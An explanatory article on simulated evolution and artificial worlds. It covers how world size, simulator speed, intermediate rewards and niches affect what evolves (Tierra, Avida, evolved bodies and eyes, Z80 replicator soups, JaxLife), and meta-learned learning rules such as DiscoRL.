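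When the agents had a compass, the run began the same way, but some used it to drift into the corners of the map, where they were safer. After about 150,000 steps, a few began to travel inland to eat and return to the water to drink, a behavior the team calls mining. They cleared the beach, and the population lasted for the full two million steps.

### What needed a large world

Bejjani and colleagues ran the Beach experiment four times on each of five map sizes. They counted a run as mining if the free biomass on land fell at least 10% from its peak. These are the results for agents with a compass:

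| Squares per side | Agents at the start | Runs with mining | Runs that died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The paper's abstract states that some behaviours appear only in sufficiently large worlds. But mining appeared in half the runs even on the smallest map, so the table supports the weaker claim that a large world makes mining appear reliably.

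Two results come closer to a real threshold. In the main Beach experiment, mining without a compass appeared only on the largest map, in one run out of four. It also appeared once on a 256-square map that started with 8,192 agents. Populations with very small networks (one layer of 32 units) all died out on the 256-square map but mined consistently on the 512-square one.

To test whether a large world is more reliable only because it is equivalent to many small ones, the team divided the same total area and number of starting agents into 4, 16 or 64 separate worlds. Mining appeared in all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but only unreliably in the 64 small ones, many of which died out. This suggests that a large world is not equivalent to many small ones.

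The team suggests that a bigger population tries out more mutations, and that a locally successful type takes longer to spread across a big map, which leaves time for alternatives. Walsman also told John that a large population is less likely to be wiped out early by a harmful mutation. On a map of fixed size, the starting number of agents made little difference, because within 50,000 steps the population settled at the size the food could support.

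Sight also helped more on larger maps. On an all-water map where agents could attack, sighted populations were about 1.3 times as large as blind ones at 128 squares per side. At 1,024 squares per side they were 2.8 times as large, averaging about 63,000 agents to the blind populations' 23,000. Blind agents tended to cluster in the corners, which may explain the trend, since larger maps have the same number of corners.

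### Generations per day

The speed of evolution in a simulated world follows from a simple formula:

generations per day = steps per second × 86,400 ÷ steps per generation

On the largest Beach map, Bejjani and colleagues' simulator runs at 55 steps per second on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, so two million steps take about ten hours. The runs with more than 60,000 sighted agents were slower, at 40 steps per second. Two million steps would have taken them 14 hours, so the team stopped them at 1.7 million to save processor time.

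The paper gives no average lifespan. At an illustrative 500 steps per generation, the Beach world would run about 9,500 generations a day, or about 4,000 in a ten-hour run.

In Lenski's experiment, a researcher moves 1% of each culture into fresh broth every day. The bacteria grow back a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so 4,000 generations take 20 months. The same number of human generations, at 25 years each, takes 100,000 years. Even if a generation in the simulation really took 5,000 steps instead of 500, the simulation would still be more than a hundred times faster than the bacteria.

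The simulation produces only about as many new individuals per day as one of Lenski's flasks. If 63,000 agents live for 500 steps each at 40 steps per second, about 435 million are born every day, and a flask produces several hundred million new bacteria in the same time. Each bacterium is also far more complicated than a grid agent.

### Many worlds at once

A graphics processor applies the same operation to thousands of numbers at once, so it can advance thousands of copies of a world at the same time. *FALCON-S* (2026) reports that its simulator of low-flying aircraft runs at most 10,000 steps per second in total on a conventional 16-core processor, and 73.6 million on a graphics processor simulating 262,144 aircraft.

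Almost all of that gain comes from simulating many aircraft at once. At the peak total speed, each aircraft advances about 280 steps per second, compared with about 625 on one core of the conventional processor. With only 16,000 aircraft, each one advances about 1,200 steps per second, but the total falls to 19.5 million steps per second.

*ReForge* (2026) simulates video streaming on a graphics processor. Each step takes about 4.5 milliseconds whether the processor is running 64 worlds or 4,096, because most of that time goes on starting the calculation. A life of 500 steps therefore takes at least 2.25 seconds, which limits the simulator to about 38,000 generations a day. Running more worlds lets the programmer test more variants in each generation, but doesn't shorten the generations.

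Parallel worlds have other drawbacks. Many separate worlds can't replace a large one if the behaviour depends on a large population, as the mining experiment showed. Runs are also hard to repeat. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences grow over many steps. Bejjani and colleagues found that restarting a run with the same random seed did not reliably produce the same history.

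### Simpler physics

The more detail a simulator computes, the fewer steps it can run per second. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) uses detailed simulations of a robot in a home. Six of them share one powerful graphics processor and run a total of 33 steps per second. One second of household time takes 30 steps, so each simulation runs slower than real life.

At the other extreme, *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) presents a harbour traffic simulator built from ship records. The simulator runs 3.1 million single-ship steps per second on a consumer graphics card. Each step covers ten seconds, so it simulates nearly a year of one ship's sailing every second. But its basic motion rule just adds a change of position and heading at each step, within loose limits, and leaves out how a hull responds to water. The speed test replayed recorded actions, so it did not include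 the time a policy needs to choose actions.

Some simulators gain speed by using approximations that run well in parallel. Tensen and colleagues handle collisions between threads by spreading the threads' positions into a blurred density map and pushing each thread away from crowded areas. Collisions are no longer exact, but the running time grows only in proportion to the number of particles, whereas the number of pairs to check would grow with the square of the population. *CRESSim-Neo* (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, 2026) simulates surgery by moving particles directly to positions that satisfy a set of constraints, because more exact methods are often too slow for training robots. On a simple test, balancing a pole on a cart, it runs 2.03 million steps per second across 8,192 worlds.

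Simulators that run at similar speeds can differ widely in accuracy. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran seven simulators on the same consumer graphics card. They also rolled a steel ball into a stack of 27 wooden cubes 16 times and compared where the real and simulated cubes ended up. Madrona was the fastest at simulating falling cubes, at 481,000 steps per second, but in the ball test its cubes were off by an average of 212 centimetres because they met too little friction. Isaac Lab ran 472,000 steps per second, only 2% fewer, and its cubes were off by an average of just 5.4 centimetres. An agent that evolved in Madrona could come to depend on the low friction.

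The figures below come from different processors and count different things, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

| Source | What the simulator advances | Steps per second, all worlds together |
|---|---|---|
| *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* | A robot in a detailed home | 33 |
| Bejjani and colleagues | A whole ecology of about 63,000 agents | 40 (2.5 million agent-steps) |
| Ou and colleagues | A cart balancing a pole | 2.03 million |
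| Pham and colleagues | One ship | 3.1 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, for the simulator Genesis | A robot arm moving at random | 11.1 million |
| *FALCON-S* | An aircraft | 73.6 million |

At the top of this range, simulation is no longer the bottleneck in training. In *FALCON-S*, it takes less than 10% of the time needed to train a policy by reinforcement learning, and updating the network takes most of the rest.

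### Shorter lives

A programmer can halve the number of steps per generation by changing one number, which doubles the number of generations per day. But selection can only act on what happens before the generation ends. If a behaviour uses energy for 400 steps and brings a benefit at step 600, an agent that lives for 500 steps bears the loss and never gets the benefit. Short lives also favour inborn responses over learning, as Shulman and Bostrom noted about animals that die young.

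A second reason to limit lifespans is to keep processors busy. When many worlds run together and the program waits for all of them to finish, the processors running short lives sit idle until the longest one ends. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, the standard test program wasted 45–48% of its steps this way until the team began refilling each slot as soon as it was free. Salimans and colleagues instead capped episode length and adjusted the cap during training. A cap of twice the average length guarantees that processors are busy at least half the time.

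### Credit for partial success

Selection depends on differences in agents' scores. If a task is so hard that every agent scores zero, the update formula has no basis for favoring one agent over another, however many there are.

Suppose a useful behaviour requires five particular mutations, each of which appears in one birth in a thousand. If only the complete set helps, a newborn gets all five at once in one birth out of 10¹⁵. At 435 million births a day, that takes about 6,000 years. If each mutation helps a little, the first appears after about a thousand births and spreads, and the second then needs about another thousand. (Mutations with no effect can also accumulate by luck, so the real gap is smaller.)

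Programmers therefore often give credit for intermediate steps. Pham and colleagues' harbour simulator rewards a ship for getting closer to its destination as well as for arriving, and penalises it for passing too near other ships. In Avida, the user can reward organisms for solving easy problems as well as hard ones.

The drawback is that the programmer has to know the intermediate steps in advance, which makes the result less of a discovery. A population may also stop improving once it earns the partial credit. In a world without scores, the intermediate steps have to be useful in themselves. Mining may have evolved this way, since the agents were already using the compass to stay in safe corners before any of them used it to travel inland.

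### Cheap tests of large populations

With a fast simulator, running the agents' networks can take longer than running the world. Bejjani and colleagues limit this time by using tiny networks. Their 63,000 sighted agents have about 1.4 billion weights in total, as many as one small language model.

Large networks need another approach. A graphics processor works fastest when it can reuse each number it fetches from memory many times. An ordinary AI service does this by applying one set of weights to many users' inputs at once. In an evolution strategy, every member of the population has different weights, so the processor uses each weight it fetches only once.

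Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solve this with a restricted kind of mutation. The weights of a network layer form a grid, or matrix, *W*. An ordinary mutation adds a random number to every entry, which takes 16.8 million random numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Their method, EGGROLL, draws only a column *a* and a row *b* of 4,096 random numbers each, and the change to each entry of *W* is one number from *a* times one from *b*. These changes form a rank-one matrix, the simplest case of a low-rank perturbation, and take only 8,192 random numbers to generate.

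The saving comes when the layer processes an input *x*:

(*W* + σ*ab*)*x* = *Wx* + σ*a*(*bx*)

The term *Wx* uses the original weights, which the whole population shares, so the processor can compute it for all members at once. The product *bx* is a single number, so multiplying it by *a* takes very little work. The program never has to build the mutated matrix.

With this method, Sarkar and colleagues reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model without mutations. For large populations of models with billions of weights, that is more than a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies. They tested a population of 1,048,576 on a single graphics processor, whereas Salimans and colleagues had used at most 1,440.

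Each mutation is crude, but an update adds up many of them, so the weights can still change in any direction. Across 16 small simulated worlds and games, EGGROLL beat ordinary evolution strategies in seven, roughly matched them in seven and did worse in two.

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that the shortcut, using rank-one mutations, can bias the average update, and constructs a case in which that update pushes the weights away from their best setting. In practice, the bias seems to matter little. When training language models, Kaya and Hashemi found that rank-eight mutations gave no consistent improvement over rank-one mutations and took 12–25% longer. They also found mirrored pairs wasteful, because comparing each copy with the average of the others roughly halves the error for the same number of tests.

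EGGROLL requires every member of the population to be a small variation on one parent. In an ecology like Harvard's, each family line accumulates its own mutations over thousands of generations, so the agents soon have no common *W* and the saving disappears.

### How little each life reveals

When a programmer can write down how a network's error depends on its weights, a technique called backpropagation can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. One pass through a network with a million weights gives a million slopes, whereas an evolution strategy gets one score from an agent's whole life. Selection by survival can provide even less information. If half the agents breed and half do not, each life provides at most one bit, and some of that is luck, such as being born near food. Selection by survival also doesn't combine the results into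 a better direction for the next mutation.

Kaya and Hashemi give a formula for the loss. Suppose the score changes roughly in a straight line for small mutations, and the program tests *N* mirrored pairs on a layer with *m* × *n* weights. The expected squared error of the estimated gradient, as a fraction of the true gradient's squared length, is

(*mn* + 1) ÷ *N*

For a 64 × 64 layer, the size that Bejjani's agents use, the error is as large as the gradient itself even after 4,097 pairs, or 8,194 lives. For a layer 4,096 wide it takes 16.8 million pairs to do that well. (Rank-one mutations add only 0.098% to the error at this size.)

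Evolution strategies can still make progress with far fewer lives, because a very noisy estimate points slightly uphill on average and the errors partly cancel over many updates. The problem is also easier than the number of weights suggests. Salimans and colleagues point out that feeding a model two copies of the same data doubles its weights without making the problem harder.

The disadvantage is also smaller in simulated worlds, because reinforcement learning usually can't backpropagate through the world either and has to estimate the gradient by trial and error. On most of the Atari games they tried, Salimans and colleagues used 3 to 10 times as much data to match a leading reinforcement learning method, but saved about two-thirds of the computation by skipping backpropagation and the estimate of future rewards.

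Selection is the better choice when there is no usable gradient. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model whose weights were all 8-bit whole numbers, which can't change by the tiny amounts that gradient methods need. It predicted text slightly better than a conventional model of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, with a loss of 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58. But it took around 180 times as many processor-hours, so evolution is hard to justify when a gradient is available.

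Evolution also has an advantage when rewards come long after the actions that led to them. Reinforcement learning typically tries random variations in an agent's actions and must then work out which of them led to the final result. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in this estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. An evolution strategy varies the weights once, at the start of a life, so a longer life adds no noise of this kind. Reinforcement learning can reduce this noise by discounting distant rewards, but this biases it against actions whose benefits come late.

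Finally, some design choices are discrete, such as whether a network has a particular connection, and no gradient leads smoothly from one option to the other. A mutation can add the connection, and selection can then act on how well the agent does with it. Selection shaped the networks' wiring this way in Heesom-Green and colleagues' food grid.

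## What simulated evolution has produced, and why it tends to stall

Simulated evolution has produced parasites, programs that do logic, bodies that learn to walk, working eyes and code that copies itself. Most of these appeared within hours or days of computing. The populations then tended to stop producing anything new, usually because they had exhausted what their world rewarded. Researchers can delay this, but nobody has clearly built a world where new things keep evolving as they have on Earth.

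### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, started from one program that could only copy itself. Ray (1995) reports that this program gave rise to parasites, hosts that resisted them, parasites that preyed on other parasites, social behaviour and cheating.

A parasite in Tierra has no copying code and runs a neighbour's instead, so it can be shorter than its host and quicker to copy. No rule rewards this. Once parasites were common, programs that could resist or exploit them had an advantage. Each new kind of program changed what the others needed to survive, which is one way evolution could keep going without goals set by the programmer.

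In Tierra, new kinds of program eventually stopped appearing, and the population either settled down or repeated itself. Russell Standish later measured the information in Tierran programs and found no growth in their complexity. This is not very surprising, because a program in Tierra benefits only from copying itself, and a short program is quicker to copy than a long one.

### Logic functions in Avida

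In Avida, programs that perform certain logic functions copy themselves faster, so selection can favor more complicated programs. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to test Darwin's idea that complex organs evolve through changes to simpler ones.

The hardest function they rewarded was EQU ("equals"), which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs a 0 where both bits are 1, and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to move the intermediate results. The shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions.

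Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Performing the easiest functions doubled a program's speed and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. A run lasted about 16,000 generations.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
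| EQU, with one or two simpler functions unrewarded | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more variants, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so neither group could have found EQU by trying programs at random. Evolving EQU required simpler functions but no particular one, since each of the eight was missing from the immediate parent of at least one of the 23 programs that first performed EQU.

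Avida records every birth, so the team could trace one successful lineage in full. EQU appeared at its 111th genetic change. Of the 60 instructions in that program, 35 were essential to EQU, and 22 of those were also essential to simpler functions. The 110th change had disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the team reversed it, the program could no longer perform EQU.

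Such lucky pairs are probably rarer in nature. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, give a rough formula for how often they arise. Suppose a harmful mutation occurs at rate μ₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction *s*, so it survives for about 1/*s* generations. If a second mutation, occurring at rate μ₂, turns it into an advantage, the pair arises at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/*s* per individual.

In Avida, a given instruction mutates into a specific other instruction about once in 10,000 copies. With *s* = 0.5, a specific pair of mutations should turn up in a population of 3,600 about once every 14,000 generations, or roughly once per run. If mutations were a thousand times rarer, the wait would be a million times longer. Most real organisms have much lower mutation rates per site than Avida's programs, although many also have far larger populations.

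Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That seems right as a defence of Darwin, but it doesn't explain where a world's intermediate steps come from. In Avida, the programmers supplied nine rewards. The lineage the researchers traced was earning all nine by its 306th change, and after that it could only get better at copying itself.

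### Bodies that make learning easier

The bodies and controllers of Karl Sims's 1994 creatures evolved together in a world with simulated physics. According to Barton and Zuidema, the creatures competed at tasks such as swimming, walking and jumping. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack later built evolved walkers as small robots that could walk in the real world. However, evolved creatures sometimes depend on errors in the simulated physics.

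Evolving a body and its controller together is awkward, because a mutation that adds a leg can ruin a controller that suited the old body. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by evolving only the body. Each newborn gets a neural network with random weights and has to learn to move through reinforcement learning.

A body in their world is a spherical head with up to ten cylindrical limbs, always symmetrical from left to right. The run starts with 576 random bodies, each with 5 million steps to learn. A body's fitness is its average reward near the end of that time. The program then repeatedly picks four bodies at random and makes a mutated copy of the best one, perhaps with an extra limb or a different joint. The copy learns from scratch and replaces the oldest body in the population. A run of about 4,000 bodies, or ten generations,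 took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

The team used three worlds: flat ground, rough ground, and rough ground where the agent also had to push a box to a target. Bodies from the box world often had forward-reaching arms, a little like pincers. When the team retrained the best bodies on eight new tasks, those from the box world learned seven of them better than those from flat ground.

Later generations also learned faster, an example of the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed more than a century ago. Learning takes time and energy, and an animal that is slow to learn to walk may die first, so variants that learn faster leave more offspring. A skill that early ancestors acquired late in life then appears earlier in their descendants, and may eventually be inborn. This happens because selection favours genes that make the skill easier to learn, not because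 anything an animal learns gets into its genes.

Gupta and colleagues measured how long agents took to reach a fixed standard, the score that the top quarter of the first population had reached. Within ten generations the average time fell by half. In one lineage on flat ground, the eighth-generation body matched its first-generation ancestor's final score in a fifth of the time, and finished with twice that score. (The average covers only the ancestors of the 100 best agents at the end, so it describes the winning lineages and not the whole population.)

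The team emphasises that nothing in the simulation selected for fast learning, since fitness depended only on performance at the end of life. But every life had the same length, so speed still mattered indirectly, because a slow learner would have learned less by the end. The team's explanation is that the evolved bodies were more stable and used less energy for their weight, which should make them easier to control from the start and help them perform better in the end. The more efficient bodies did learn faster and score higher, though this is a correlation.

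### Eyes for different tasks

In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) used the same two loops to study eyes. An evolutionary algorithm altered the eyes of 16 agents per generation, and each agent then had up to a million steps to learn to use them. One group had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls, and the other had to pick out food from similar-looking poison.

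After 50 generations, the maze agents typically had seven simple eyes spread around the body, with four photoreceptors each, or 28 in total. The food-seekers had two forward-facing eyes, each with a 15 × 15 grid of photoreceptors, or 450 in total. The team ran each task five times from different random starts, so the difference is unlikely to be the result of one lucky run.

A second experiment started with the food-seekers' eyes and let only the pupil evolve. The pupil shrank almost to a pinhole, which made the image sharper but darker, and fitness levelled off. From generation 30, the experiment also let a transparent element in front of the receptors evolve. Performance dropped at first, because a randomly shaped lens works worse than no lens. By about generation 50 the element had begun to focus light, and the pupil then widened again without blurring the image.

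Some press accounts made this sound more spontaneous than it was. According to Lund University's *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision*, the creatures developed vision from scratch and "weren't given any instructions". heise online's *AI Simulates Evolution* has insect and lens eyes arising "without external specifications". In fact the researchers built in a good deal:

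- The first agents descended from one that already had an eye, with a working photoreceptor and a 45-degree field of view.
- Mutations could add or remove photoreceptors and eyes, or move the eyes, but could not invent a new kind of part.
- The body was a sphere with symmetrical eyes along its equator. In the maze, an eye could add receptors only in a horizontal row.
- Agents earned rewards for moving through the maze or towards the food, and lost points for touching walls or poison.
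- The lens was a 4 × 4 grid of adjustable numbers and a refractive index, which the team switched on partway through.

MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems* is more accurate, because it describes the starting parts as those of a camera: sensors, lenses, apertures and processors.

The claim about insect eyes also needs correcting, because most maze agents ended up with clusters of receptors that resemble the eyes of Strepsiptera, an unusual group of parasitic insects. Some agents had earlier passed through a stage with many single-receptor eyes, as in an ordinary compound eye. Tiwary and colleagues suspect that ordinary compound eyes didn't last because the model omits things that favour them, such as how tightly tiny eyes can pack together.

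Still, nobody specified which eye the program should build, so the experiment is decent evidence that the task can determine the arrangement of an animal's optical parts. It doesn't show how photoreceptors or lens tissue arose.

### Starting from random bytes

Tierra and Avida each began with a hand-written program that copied itself. The simulation in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) began with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each, spread across 32 separate grids. The bytes are machine code for the Z80, an old and simple processor.

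Each grid has its own polynomial, and in every round each program has to compute it for three random inputs. A program that succeeds is very likely to meet another program, while one that fails has a 30% chance of doing so. When two programs meet, the simulator joins them end to end, runs the result as a single 64-byte program, cuts it in half and puts the halves back. If the first program's code happens to write its own bytes over the second program, there are now two copies of the first. The simulator never does the copying, so computing the polynomial correctly doesn't help a program spread unless it can also reproduce.

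Over a million rounds, self-copying programs reliably emerged and took over. The earliest were long chains of instructions that copied two bytes at a time. They filled all 32 bytes of a program and displaced programs that could do arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell. Later, much shorter copiers spread, using the Z80 instruction LDIR, which copies a block of memory. These copiers left most of the program free for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks rose.

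The shorter copiers took over even without tasks because they survived mutation better, but tasks sped up the takeover. When the team removed LDIR and two related instructions from the language, populations evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. Without tasks, this loop had still not fully taken over after ten million rounds.

"From nothing" is therefore only partly accurate. The programmers supplied a test, a language with copying instructions, and a rule that lets programs overwrite each other. The choice of language matters a lot. *Computational Life* (2024), a forerunner of this work, includes a language in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators that copied whole programs appeared fairly quickly in that language.

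The earlier paper also argued that encounters between programs are a good way to find replicators. A Google group that includes some of the same researchers has since corrected this claim. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests whether a given program copies itself. Previously, researchers could identify a replicator only after its copies had filled the population, so they couldn't separate its origin from its spread.

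In their system, which uses 64-byte programs in a different language, encounters produced the first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs from uniformly random bytes took 29 million, but only 450,000 when half the bytes were working instructions. A process that changed about 1% of the bytes at a time also found a replicator faster than encounters did once the team had tuned the mix of bytes, though with uniform bytes it was far slower. Encounters are still necessary for a replicator to spread, but they don't seem to be an especially good way of finding one.

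### Why stepping stones matter

In Cicala and colleagues' experiments, 5% of meetings paired a program with a partner from anywhere in the population instead of from a neighbouring square. Without these long-distance meetings, no grid solved anything harder than a linear polynomial. When half of all meetings were long-distance, the populations did worse on the harder tasks than they did at 5%.

The team then gave all 524,288 programs the same polynomial, which put 32 times as many programs on each task. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. The populations that failed seem to have lacked useful code from other tasks, since their larger size alone did not help.

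The team also ran a test that gave programs partial credit for outputs numerically close to the right answer, but the results were about the same. Rewards for simpler functions were decisive in the Avida experiment, but those functions used many of the instructions that EQU needed. A program whose output happens to be close to *x*² may have no code in common with one that can multiply. So an intermediate reward probably helps only if it favours parts that the final solution can reuse.

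The right parts are hard to guess in advance. Solutions to the harder polynomials tended to descend from solutions to particular easier ones. A population trained on tasks in the order of a common line of descent did markedly better on quadratic and cubic polynomials than one trained on tasks ordered from easy to hard.

Populations solved more of the harder tasks in a version where the simulator did the copying, because programs didn't have to evolve reproduction and could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. Random soups may be a good way to study the origin of reproduction, but on this evidence they are not the best way to evolve problem solvers.

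### Scaling up JaxLife

Perhaps populations stall because their worlds contain too little to discover. In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried to build a much richer world, where agents can eat, breed, reshape the ground, send messages and program robots. The team proved that a large enough set of robots could carry out any computation, and programmed some by hand to patrol a line, fertilise land or push agents along.

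The evolved agents made modest use of this. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents formed a diagonal strip of fertile ground and travelled along it, and the robots helped produce food there. Later the strip collapsed and energy use fell. The agents also became more sensitive to one another's messages, though that doesn't show that the messages meant anything. The evolved robots did nothing as elaborate as the hand-programmed ones, so agents don't necessarily build complicated machines in a world that permits them.

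The team also varied the number of agents to test whether more computation would produce more complexity. Very small populations formed no large patterns, and bigger ones formed stripes. But energy use per agent stayed about the same until the population reached 256. At that size the agents exhausted their main food source and went through booms and crashes, and their messages had almost no effect on behaviour. Lu and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned to ignore messages because too many came from neighbours acting at random.

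The test used only 256 agents, which may be far too few to support a firm conclusion. Bejjani and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of agents and found that some behaviours appear much more reliably in larger worlds. Neither study shows complexity rising steadily with computation.

### Why novelty runs out

The simplest reason evolution stalls is that the simulated world offers too little to adapt to. In Tierra, for example, little is left to improve once programs copy themselves efficiently. Limits on the organism have the same effect. Cicala and colleagues name the 32-byte limit on their programs as one reason the programs stop at fairly simple arithmetic.

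Many worlds also don't reward intermediate steps, as in the Avida experiment where all 50 populations failed to evolve EQU. Making a world richer may worsen the problem, since it adds complicated possibilities without making the first steps towards them useful.

Fixed niches are a deeper problem. A niche is a way of surviving and reproducing, and in most of these worlds the programmer decides how many there are. Avida had nine rewards, the soup had 32 polynomials, and each population of eyes had one task. Once evolution has filled the available niches, it refines the organisms in them. On Earth, organisms create niches for one another, as trees did for climbers and animals did for parasites. Tierra's parasites and their hosts did this too, but only for a few rounds.

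Researchers also disagree about how to recognise success. They call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing novelty without limit, but no finite run can show that it will. It also isn't obvious what should count as new, since a random number generator produces new sequences endlessly without producing anything interesting.

The best-known test, developed by Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, uses statistics to measure whether new components keep arising and persisting in a way that suggests they are useful. When Bedau and colleagues applied these statistics in 1997 to a system much like Tierra, they did not find the pattern seen in the fossil record. A later simulation called Geb reportedly passed, but Lu and colleagues, who mention this result, still describe Geb as relatively simple. If a simple world can pass, the test misses at least part of what people hoped for. JaxLife uses other measures,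 such as energy use per agent, but energy use can rise simply because food is plentiful.

### Attempts to keep evolution going

The evidence is clearest for connecting niches. In Cicala and colleagues' soup, it took populations from evaluating linear polynomials to evaluating cubic ones, and with 64 niches some programs could evaluate polynomials of degree six. But the programmers wrote the list of tasks, so connecting niches helps a population get further along that list but doesn't add new tasks to it.

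An obvious next step is to add training worlds by evolving them along with the agents. Another is to start with agents that already know a lot, such as the language models in TerraLingua. That avoids the slow early stages but makes it harder to tell whether an apparent invention is new or came from the training data.

Researchers can also search for better worlds instead of better creatures. In 2024 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues at MIT, the company Sakana AI and elsewhere built ASAL, which does this with foundation models, large networks trained on huge collections of images and text. ASAL runs a candidate world, takes pictures of it, and has a model convert each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. It can then search for rules that produce pictures that match a written description, keep changing over time, or differ from those of every world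 found so far.

The search turned up new lifelike patterns in several well-known systems, including simulated flocks and cellular automata, which are grids where each cell changes according to its neighbours. It replaces a person watching thousands of simulations to pick out the interesting ones. It also provides a usable measure of novelty, but that measure depends on which visual differences the model detects. Images of a world could keep scoring as new while nothing in it gained any ability, and a population of programs that learned to multiply might look the same as before.

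## Developing practical AI in artificial worlds

Simulated populations tend to stall when left alone, so engineers who want useful AI usually intervene. They use toy universes as an easy source of experience and design much of the rest of the system themselves. In 2025 Google DeepMind used 103 simulated environments to discover a learning rule that also worked well outside them, and Apple trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Other teams generate worlds that get harder as the agent improves, or train a neural network to act as the simulator. Most of these projects rely little on mutation and selection.

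### Selecting good learners

An outer loop finds agents with good instincts if it scores them at birth, and agents that learn well if it scores them after they have had time to learn. The bodies that evolved in Gupta and colleagues' work learned well through this second process, known as the Baldwin effect. The outer loop can adjust an agent's body, its starting weights, or the rule that changes those weights after each experience. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to shape all three in animals. Engineers need to find a good learning rule only once, because every later agent can use it.

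The timing of the score matters too. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, models a childhood in which every failure carries a chance of death. If L(θₖ) is the logarithm of the chance of surviving step *k* with the weights the child has by then, the logarithm of its chance of surviving all *n* steps is

log F = L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) + … + L(θₙ)

Suppose an animal has a 99% chance of surviving each day until it learns a skill, and a 99.9% chance afterwards. An animal that takes 100 days to learn the skill has a 37% chance of surviving those 100 days. One that takes ten days has an 83% chance of surviving the same 100 days, although both end up equally skilled.

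A simulator also allows a faster search than mutation. If every step of learning is differentiable, backpropagation through the learning process can show how a small change in the learning rule would have changed the result. Suppose an agent has one weight, which starts at 0, and its score is −(weight − 1)². Its learning rule adds 2η to the weight, and an outer loop tunes η. With η = 0.1, the weight becomes 0.2 and the score is −0.64. The slope of the score with respect to η, called the meta-gradient, is −2 × (0.2 − 1) × 2 = 3.2. The outer loop raises η by 0.05 times this slope, to 0.26. The next agent also starts at 0, but ends at 0.52 with a score of −0.23.

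Grimmer shows that a lineage changing by mutation and selection behaves like a noisy climb up the gradient of log F. Evolution and meta-gradients therefore search in roughly the same direction, but a meta-gradient gets much more information from each life. Grimmer also estimates that the people in an unbroken line of parents and children have together heard about 730 billion words over the past 100,000 years. That is more than twice the roughly 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. But at 25 years per generation, selection had only about 4,000 chances to act in that time.

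### A learning rule from 103 environments

Human experts wrote the update equations of ordinary reinforcement learning. DiscoRL, the method described in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), replaces them with a neural network called the meta-network. The page accompanies their paper in *Nature*.

Each agent outputs action probabilities and a set of predictions with no preset meaning. The meta-network reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent's outputs. The agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. At first the meta-network's weights are random, so its targets don't help the agents learn. The program measures the reward collected by a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and uses the meta-gradient to change the meta-network so that future agents will collect more.

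The outer loop tunes the meta-network's weights, using the agents' reward as the score. Like evolution, the method has two loops and a population of short-lived agents, but it uses gradients instead of mutation, and the agents don't reproduce. According to Gaspard (2026), each agent in *GREMLIN* lived for 20 million to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it.

The first rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari video games. The team then used it, unchanged, to train new agents on two sets of environments not used to discover it: ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. According to the *Nature* paper, Disco57 beat the leading hand-written methods on both Atari and ProcGen. On NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 contest with more than 40 teams, without using any game-specific knowledge.

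A second rule, Disco103, was developed using all three sets together and did even better on unfamiliar tasks. Oh and colleagues found that the unnamed predictions had come to contain useful information, such as whether a large reward was approaching.

Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps of experience, and discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU processor cores.

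Gaspard compared the Disco103 rule with DQN, a well-known hand-written method from 2015, on six games, using small networks and 4 million steps per agent. Disco103 did better on two games and worse on four. This setting was much smaller than the one in which the rule was developed, so the result is better evidence of the rule's range than of its best performance.

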